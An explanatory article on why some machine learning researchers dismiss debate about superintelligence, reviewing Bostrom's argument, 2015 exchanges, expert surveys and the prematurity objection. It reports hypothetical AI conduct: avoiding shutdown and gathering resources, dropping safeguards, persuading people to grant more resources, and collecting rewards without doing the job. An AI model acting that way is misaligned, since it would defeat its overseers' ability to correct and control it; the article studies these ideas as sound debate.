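# Why some machine learning researchers call the superintelligence debate a waste of time

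## What are researchers objecting to when they call superintelligence talk a waste of time?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Since about 2014, philosophers, technology executives and some computer scientists have warned that such a system could wipe out humanity. Many researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have replied that the subject does not deserve the attention. The dispute continues. In October 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

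Both sides use several of the same terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI more capable than AGI. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI builds better AI, faster each time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A safety advocate is a person who argues publicly that advanced AI may be catastrophic and that work to prevent this should start now. Many safety advocates are also researchers, so "researchers against advocates" is only a rough description of the two camps.

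### The case for concern

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, set out the core of the argument in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, built this into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs like this:

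1. No known law of nature rules out a machine that matches people at every intellectual task, AI research included.
2. A machine that is better than people at AI research could improve its successors, perhaps very quickly.
3. Intelligence does not bring good aims with it. A system can be extremely good at pursuing a goal that leaves out most of what people care about, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to avoid shutdown.
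4. People could not reliably correct a system that outmatched them.
5. Someone therefore has to solve alignment before such a system exists.

Bostrom illustrates the fourth step with gorillas, which now live at the mercy of a cleverer primate species (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile). The chain includes no date, since Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions, and it does not require the machine to be conscious.

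### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as quoted by TRANSCEND. Later that year, he told an audience at MIT that "we are summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December that AI could end the human race. On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Gates said he agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, contrasted Gates's remark with the views of scientists who were unconcerned.

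None of the three men was an AI researcher, and the journalist Erik Sofge made that the point of his reply, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015). Sofge had already asked people who worked on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, about superintelligence, and he published their answers right away. He wrote that he had chosen them for their research history, not for opinions they had already published. They were Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of the startup Vicarious; LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Sofge concluded that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them", and asked why anyone should listen to Gates if the people closest to the work considered the topic a low research priority.

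"Low priority" is a milder verdict than "no danger", and four people at three organisations cannot establish either one for a whole field. LeCun's position was also less dismissive than the headline. Ramez Naam's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) quotes LeCun on what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and dropping its safeguards. LeCun observed that most people who asked this were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists", which, as Naam quoted it, does not answer the question. But LeCun also said that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising calls for thought, precautionary measures and guidelines, much as bioethics panels had met before genetic engineering was in wide use. That statement appears in the blogger Scott Alexander's rejoinder to Sofge and Naam, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star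 Codex, May 2015), which also lists prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, beginning with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook.

Some of the objections from those months don't address Bostrom's argument at all. Among the researchers Naam quoted, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained that the dystopian vision confuses intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman of Brown University called it unrealistic to dread computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that hardly anyone he talked to thought the field was on a path to sentience. But a machine can do harm at step three just by pursuing a badly chosen goal very well, without waking up or choosing its own purposes. The researchers were, though, answering the version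 of the argument that had reached the newspapers, which included talk of demons.

Defenders of Bostrom's book thought its critics had also mistaken the source of its influence. Etzioni had attacked the surveys that Bostrom used to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the book's impact came from the clarity of its explanation. Showing that the forecasts are weak does not address the book's step-by-step argument.

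### Three claims under one complaint

Researchers who call the superintelligence debate a waste of time may mean that the danger is unreal or too remote to matter, that nobody can do anything useful about it now, or that the discussion itself does harm. Critics and journalists often conflate these claims. Doubt about the danger does lend some support to the other two, since without a danger there is nothing to prepare for and every scare does only harm. Still, none of the three claims entails another, and different evidence bears on each. Forecasts and facts about algorithms bear on the danger. Whether useful work is possible is a question of research method, and whether the talk does harm depends on its effects on funding, politics and public opinion.

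Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, doubted the danger and rejected the other two claims. An intelligence explosion will not happen by accident, argued Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, because it takes four steps, repeated in a loop:

- The system runs experiments on the world, since outside fields such as mathematics pure reasoning seldom adds to knowledge.
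- From the experiments it discovers simplifying structures, which offer shortcuts around problems whose cost otherwise grows exponentially with their size.
- It turns these discoveries into new hardware and new algorithms.
- It gives its creations the autonomy and the resources to begin the loop again.

Dietterich considered only the last step dangerous, and in 2015 he knew of no system that had taken it. He could not rule out an intelligence explosion, and said engineers should prevent one by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to the things it designs. He thought this would be easy in practice, and he dismissed as material for science fiction the worry that a devious system might persuade people to give it more. A safety advocate would challenge that point, because step four of Bostrom's argument concerns systems that outmatch the people who set the limits.

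Later that year Dietterich returned to the subject with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, held that runaway self-improvement runs counter to what computer scientists understand about the limits of algorithms, although they allowed that self-design might still produce large jumps in competence. They wanted researchers to study the loss of control over AI even if the risks were "very small and far in the future", and to keep a two-way channel open with the public. Bengio took a similar line a few months afterwards, in an interview with Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. Machines did improve themselves, Bengio said, but slowly and in narrow ways, and people who feared a takeover were overestimating the progress so far. Asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, he replied: "Absolutely. We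 ought to be talking about these things." (Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger itself.)

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for work on quantum computing, objected that nothing useful could be done about superintelligence. He had followed the alignment community since about 2006 but kept his distance from it. His objection held even if the danger was real. He asked a student audience to suppose that a superintelligence could one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be as powerless against it as chimpanzees are against people. "What do you want me to do about it?" he said. In his experience, a science makes progress only if it has experiments or, failing that, a rigorous mathematical theory, and alignment seemed to him to have neither. Without them, he argued, researchers can't find out when they are wrong, and a field may end up working on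 whatever its leaders call important.

Aaronson once objected that the problem was not tractable, but by the time he gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he had dropped that objection and was spending a year on safety research at OpenAI, the company that trained the language model GPT-3. He did not think GPT-3 could destroy the world, but researchers could now experiment on it and similar systems, try out safety measures and see which ones failed. A person can therefore change their mind about whether the problem is tractable without changing their estimate of the danger. Anyone who repeats Aaronson's old objection today has to show that researchers can learn nothing about stronger systems from these experiments.

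Bostrom himself has partly supported the third claim, that talk does harm. He told Joe Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, that somebody has to identify the issue so that money and talent go into it, and added, "Beyond that, though, I think the alarm is counterproductive." His reason was that alarm alienates AI researchers, who will have to put any safety technique into practice. He objected to the tone of the discussion but wanted the discussion to continue.

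The broader charge, that the subject does damage by dominating public debate, tends to come from people who also doubt the danger, such as Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the existential threat from AI, and the press covered it. Cerf (2026) interviewed Jordan late that month in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Jordan declined to call superintelligence absurd. He called it a science-fiction term, harmless as a topic behind the scenes but "very, very harmful" to technology and young people as the dominant discourse. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that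 the companies' talk of AI that programs its own successors is a trope from the 1960s. He concedes in the title that pursuing superintelligence can do damage even if it is a fairy tale.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they find in both utopian and dystopian writers. They group it instead with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming agents. This view is compatible with expecting AI to change a great deal, so their objection to superintelligence talk does not imply that AI is overrated.

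### Doubt about superintelligence and support for safety work

Many of the objectors support research on making AI systems safe. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (Korbonits, 2015) lists LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

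When Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who contributed to the letter, explained its purpose to Sofge for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and a job for "a few people" who might first work out whether there was a problem to define. He himself was concerned about systems that receive a high-level goal and reach it in a way nobody anticipated. Days after the letter appeared, Musk, whose language the sceptics most disliked, pledged $10 million for the kind of work they had endorsed, research to keep AI beneficial. The institute was to hand out the grants.

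Selman's everyday worry is a small version of the alignment problem. Dietterich and Horvitz described a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They wrote that many scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. Two researchers can therefore agree on an experiment but disagree about whether it has anything to do with human extinction.

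Other sceptics have also combined the two attitudes. Etzioni called Musk irresponsible but told Carmichael that he admired Bostrom's research centre and thought it reasonable to study malevolent AI over fifty or a hundred years. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, thought Musk was alarmist and that superintelligence did not need immediate attention. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Walsh nonetheless welcomed the "healthy research community" working on safeguards and agreed with Musk that governments needed to act. Ng, who compared the fear with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, seems to have been more dismissive. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks* wrote that Ng saw no use in predictions beyond five years, while LeCun and Bengio approved of long-term safety work, but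 this is a reader's summary and not Ng's own account.

Alexander concluded on Slate Star Codex that sceptics and believers wanted nearly the same thing: a few bright people doing preliminary work, with no panic and no bans. That was a fair description of Selman, Horvitz and LeCun's views in 2015, but it fits 2026 less well because proposals now go further. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued against calls to slow AI development, which had followed warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft. His case rested partly on the limits of current systems, which he said only replay what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development. The exception has some importance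 because an intelligence explosion would most plausibly begin in software.

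## How many AI researchers hold this view?

The newest figure is from November 2026, when Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. If the researchers surveyed are representative of the field, those who want development to continue at full speed are now a minority.

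That still doesn't establish how many researchers take superintelligence seriously. Someone may want a slower pace because of job losses or disinformation, and "slowing or stopping" combines two very different policies. The answer options also matter. Severin Field asked people in several careers when AGI should arrive, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the four possible answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. A participant who picked "soon, but not as fast as possible" wants both AGI soon and some restraint, but whoever writes the headline has to put that person on one side or the other.

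### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts because some people feared superintelligence while others ignored it or called it science fiction. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. The median respondent saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, by some point between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents thought there was about a one in three chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

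Oren Etzioni attacked these numbers, and he had a point about the sample. People who travel to a conference on AGI presumably already think the subject is worth their time. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied, and they gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, compared with 18% for the whole sample.

In 2016 Etzioni ran a poll of his own. He wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, which elects as fellows people with long records of achievement. Eighty answered, a response rate of 41%. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it:

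| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni combined the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" with the 20 who said never, and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review ran his article under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. They in effect combined the 54 with the 6 who expected superintelligence sooner, which meant that three quarters of the fellows expected it to arrive. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's tally counted one of the field's best-known worriers among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom's views would also have fitted that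 answer, because he thought the respondents to his own survey had given too little weight to late dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll had no question about threat. The 80 answers don't support their headline, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, either, because a fellow who expects superintelligence in 2070 may look forward to it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

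AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, has since run much larger surveys that include direct questions about the danger. It writes to everyone who has recently published at leading machine learning conferences, rather than hand-picking experts. Among other things, it asks them when unaided machines will outperform people at every task, and how likely it is that the long-run effect on humanity will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

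| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%, while the date by which they expected advanced AI moved 13 years earlier. Their estimate of the risk therefore does not seem to depend much on how soon they expect the technology to arrive.

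Responses also varied widely around the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, while 25% gave it zero. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The average probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, described the fears as becoming more moderate.

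In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. A newspaper can therefore accurately report either that most researchers are optimistic or that most see a real chance of catastrophe.

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) presented the survey's median as a claim made by researchers as a group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted the survey's critics. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI who thought an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk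 perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. He said almost any result from such questions could feed alarm. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey dwelt on extinction without specifying how it would happen.

### Wording and missing replies

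Dietterich's complaint can be checked against the survey, because AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in several ways. Every respondent who finished the survey answered the question about extremely bad outcomes and also one of three questions about extinction, which AI Impacts assigned at random. These are the results for 2023:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of AI that beats people at every task is extremely bad | 5% | 9% |
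| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19.4% |

Only the question about the long-run effect required people to assume that the machine will exist, and it had the lowest average. Dietterich objected to that assumption, but it does not seem to have inflated the result. However, the question's format also differed from the others. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have kept the share for the worst one small.

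AI Impacts got a more awkward result from its question about control. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. But the median answer to the narrower question was 10%, twice the median for the broader one, probably because naming a mechanism makes the event easier to picture. A campaigner who wants a striking number will quote the 10%. It is a real survey result, but part of it comes from the question's wording.

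Forecast dates depend even more on how the question is worded. The Decoder reported that respondents in 2023 saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, and an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. A machine that does every task better than a person could do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The same survey can therefore be cited as evidence that researchers consider AGI either near or far.

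In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written in October 2025, Grace draws the opposite lesson from the questions about catastrophe. Grace argues that the finding is robust because four different wordings produced a median of 5% or more. The answers do make it hard to conclude that the typical respondent considers the risk to be zero. But they don't show whether that respondent means 5%, 2% or "small, though I wouldn't rule it out", because people who lack a considered view often give a round number.

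Then there are the researchers who never replied. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people in 2023 and heard back from 2,778. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that exactly half of those who replied, 1,389 people, put the risk at 5% or more. The share among everyone invited then depends on some 17,200 people whose opinions nobody knows:

- If half of them also put the risk at 5% or more, the share for the whole group is 50%.
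- If a quarter of them do, it drops to 28%.
- If three quarters of them do, it rises to 72%.
- If none of them do, it is 7%.

The extreme case is unrealistic. AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers and found them similar for most groups. This makes a large bias less likely, but the comparison covers only traits that the organisers can look up, which don't include opinions about extinction. Dietterich, for one, stayed out of the survey because of his views, and his answers would presumably have lowered the numbers.

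Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the general extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about this danger, but the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered bands instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Nobody can say how much of the gap each of these explains. The audience was also gloomier than the leading figures in the existential-risk and AI safety communities who filled in a questionnaire in February 2026. Those respondents gave a median chance of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

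The researchers also disagree with one another. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including expert polls. Kauk warns that the models may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

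### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025), while 51% called AGI inevitable. The team complained that the range of views among researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom run AI companies. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

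The figures on speed and inevitability don't support a conclusion that strong. A researcher who calls AGI inevitable and wants to approach it slowly might be worried about extinction, or about copyright. Respondents' views on copyright differed by employer. People in the AI industry were more willing than the British public to let companies train models on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academics sided with the public. So the mix of academics and company staff in a sample can affect its results even on subjects that have little to do with extinction.

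In a survey for the AAAI's report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. The question was about a method, so the figure doesn't prove that AGI is far off, although sceptics like to quote it as proof. A respondent could think that larger models and more data won't be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. The phrase "current AI approaches" also refers to something different each year.

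About 77% of the AAAI's respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to fully control AGI systems. The field may have changed its mind in the twenty months after the majority for "slowing or stopping" in Sandle's report, but the two results don't establish that. A person can consistently oppose a halt and favour a slowdown, and the two groups of respondents may differ in other ways.

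Experts' recent predictions about the pace of AI progress have also been poor. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how well the best AI system would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results soon suggested the experts were substantially underestimating progress. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction in many fields) and 2037 for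 the public. Working close to AI evidently gives people an advantage over the public, but not over good generalist forecasters. A count of researchers who think AGI is distant is therefore much better evidence of what researchers believe than of when AGI will arrive.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much concern possible developments over the next thirty years deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed (79%), then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful weapons such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%). None of these requires a superintelligence. However, respondents could select as many as they liked, so a high score for deepfakes doesn't imply less concern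 about extinction.

For a newer ranking, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech consulted 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the experts considered AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The study had three rounds in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most of the responsibility for addressing the risks, and thought that users and the public would suffer most of the harm. Because the organisers recruited specialists in AI risk, the study is a poor guide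 to what ordinary machine learning researchers think.

The same caution applies to petitions. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. With so many signatories, some of them very senior, it is hard to argue that only outsiders worry about AI that improves AI. But a petition doesn't show what share of a company's staff refused to sign or never saw it, and not every employee is a researcher.

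### Whether researchers think the subject deserves attention

"AGI is far off", "the risk is small" and "people should stop discussing this" are separate opinions, and the surveys cover them very unevenly. There is a great deal of data on when researchers expect AGI, and a fair amount on how likely they think catastrophe is, although the wording of those questions causes problems. The waste-of-time complaint is about whether the discussion is worth having, which pollsters have mostly asked about indirectly.

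AI Impacts came close to measuring this in its 2016 survey. It showed respondents Russell's argument that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective could do great damage, and asked whether this was an important problem. Seventy per cent called it at least moderately important. The survey then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI, and 63% answered "less valuable" or "much less valuable". So at least 33% of respondents must have thought that the problem mattered but that other work should come first. This is the prematurity argument, the claim that superintelligence is too distant or too ill-defined for useful work now. It may well have been the most common position in the field in 2016.

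The share of researchers who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 48% to about 70%.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues put a more direct question to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the views of 327 active researchers. 58% agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field. Only 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of an all-out nuclear war. So at least a fifth wanted the field to study AGI but did not find a catastrophe of that size plausible, a position similar to the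 one Dietterich and Horvitz took in 2015.

Field's survey found still broader support, with 78% of participating experts agreeing that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That statement was easy to agree with, since "catastrophic risks" can include engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bostrom's point about gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether ignorance explains the lack of concern, as a safety advocate will say, or whether researchers who find the subject unpromising don't read about it.

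None of these pollsters asked researchers whether public debate about superintelligence wastes time or does harm. The closest question, from 2016, was about the public's knowledge, specifically how much public concern comes from misunderstandings of AI research. The London team recommended that policymakers and researchers work on harms already of clear public concern instead of speculating about future ones, but its respondents did not vote on that advice. The data also can't distinguish a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is tired of reading about it in the newspapers from one who gives the same estimate and welcomes the coverage.

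## Is it too early to discuss superintelligence?

Early in 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng about the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng argued that it was too early to work on the problem. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years Mars may be crowded and polluted, and people may be dying there, he argued, but nobody can do anything productive about that today. He added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*.

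Ng had a technical reason for thinking the problem was so far off. Translation programs had by then been trained on practically every parallel text in English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so remote. Language models now translate well, although they too are trained on vastly more text than any person reads. Ng was right that machines learn differently, but that difference was a poor guide to what they would be able to do.

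### Distance and preparation time

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) agreed that there were probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines, but denied that this was a reason to wait. He argued that when to start on a serious problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to build.

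Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. TIME retells a story from his book *Human Compatible* in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

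The aliens and the asteroid are both certain to arrive, but Ng doubted that superintelligence was. Most experts didn't rule it out, since three quarters of the fellows in Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll expected it at some point. Allan Dafoe and Russell asked in MIT Technology Review whether people should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts place them more than 25 years away. Put that way, the answer is obviously no. But astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass, so a defence team would know what it had to push. Researchers who wanted to make superintelligence safe in 2015 had no comparable description of it.

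### Safety for a machine nobody has designed

LeCun made this point in June 2026, when he compared regulating superintelligent AI today with regulating jet engines in 1920. No jet engine existed then, so an engineer could not have said how hot a turbine blade would run or how it would crack. LeCun's remarks in Seoul that October showed that he doesn't object to safety standards as such. He claims that they have to be developed along with the design.

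Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin had argued this more fully in 2017, in *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real*, published in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They wrote that the case for existential risk from superintelligence "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Many other threats are logically possible too, they argued, and before responding to one, people need a decent estimate of how likely it is and a good understanding of the technology behind it. In their view, climate change and gene editing met both conditions, but AI was too immature for a credible risk assessment.

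Dubhashi and Lappin considered the probability of superintelligence "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", because of the state of the field. Almost all the recent advances relied on large amounts of labelled training data, but most of the world's data has no labels. The successes were in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and none of the algorithms improved itself in a loop, as I. J. Good had imagined. Copying the brain offered no shortcut either, since scientists had mapped the complete nervous system of the nematode worm and still understood little about how its simple brain works. They thought the real danger was job losses, and cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western economies within a few decades.

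These researchers wrote that progress in AI comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. That was a fair reply to futurists who draw smooth exponential curves, but it also undermines the researchers' own confidence, because if nobody can anticipate the next breakthrough, it may not be far away.

They also did not reject all safety research. They praised a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues for grounding its concerns in real machine learning, and some of those concerns don't depend much on the details of a future design. For example, many learning systems receive a numerical reward for good results, and they may find a way to collect the reward without doing the job. Researchers can study this in small programs today. Russell makes the more ambitious claim that any machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown. This assumes that a superintelligence would pursue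 a fixed objective, which is a guess about its design, so LeCun's objection still partly applies.

The jet comparison can also support writing some rules early. Nobody in 1920 could have written a rule about turbine blades, but rules on pilot licences, regular inspections and crash investigations apply to an aircraft whatever engine it has. Similar rules for AI would require developers to report incidents or to let outsiders test a model before release.

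### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

If AI improves slowly on its way past human level, people can fix each fault as it appears and need less preparation. François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argued in 2017 that a sudden intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest AI safety advocates, answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

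Chollet held that intelligence is a property of a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, in a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Today's people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its great open problems. Creating an AI takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and billions of brains, so Chollet expected that a single AI, like a single person, could not build something greater than itself.

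He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a program that has to predict the tosses of a possibly biased coin without knowing anything about the bias. Laplace's rule sets the probability of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of one in six. If the coin comes up heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses, and it would work just as well if the figure were 7%.

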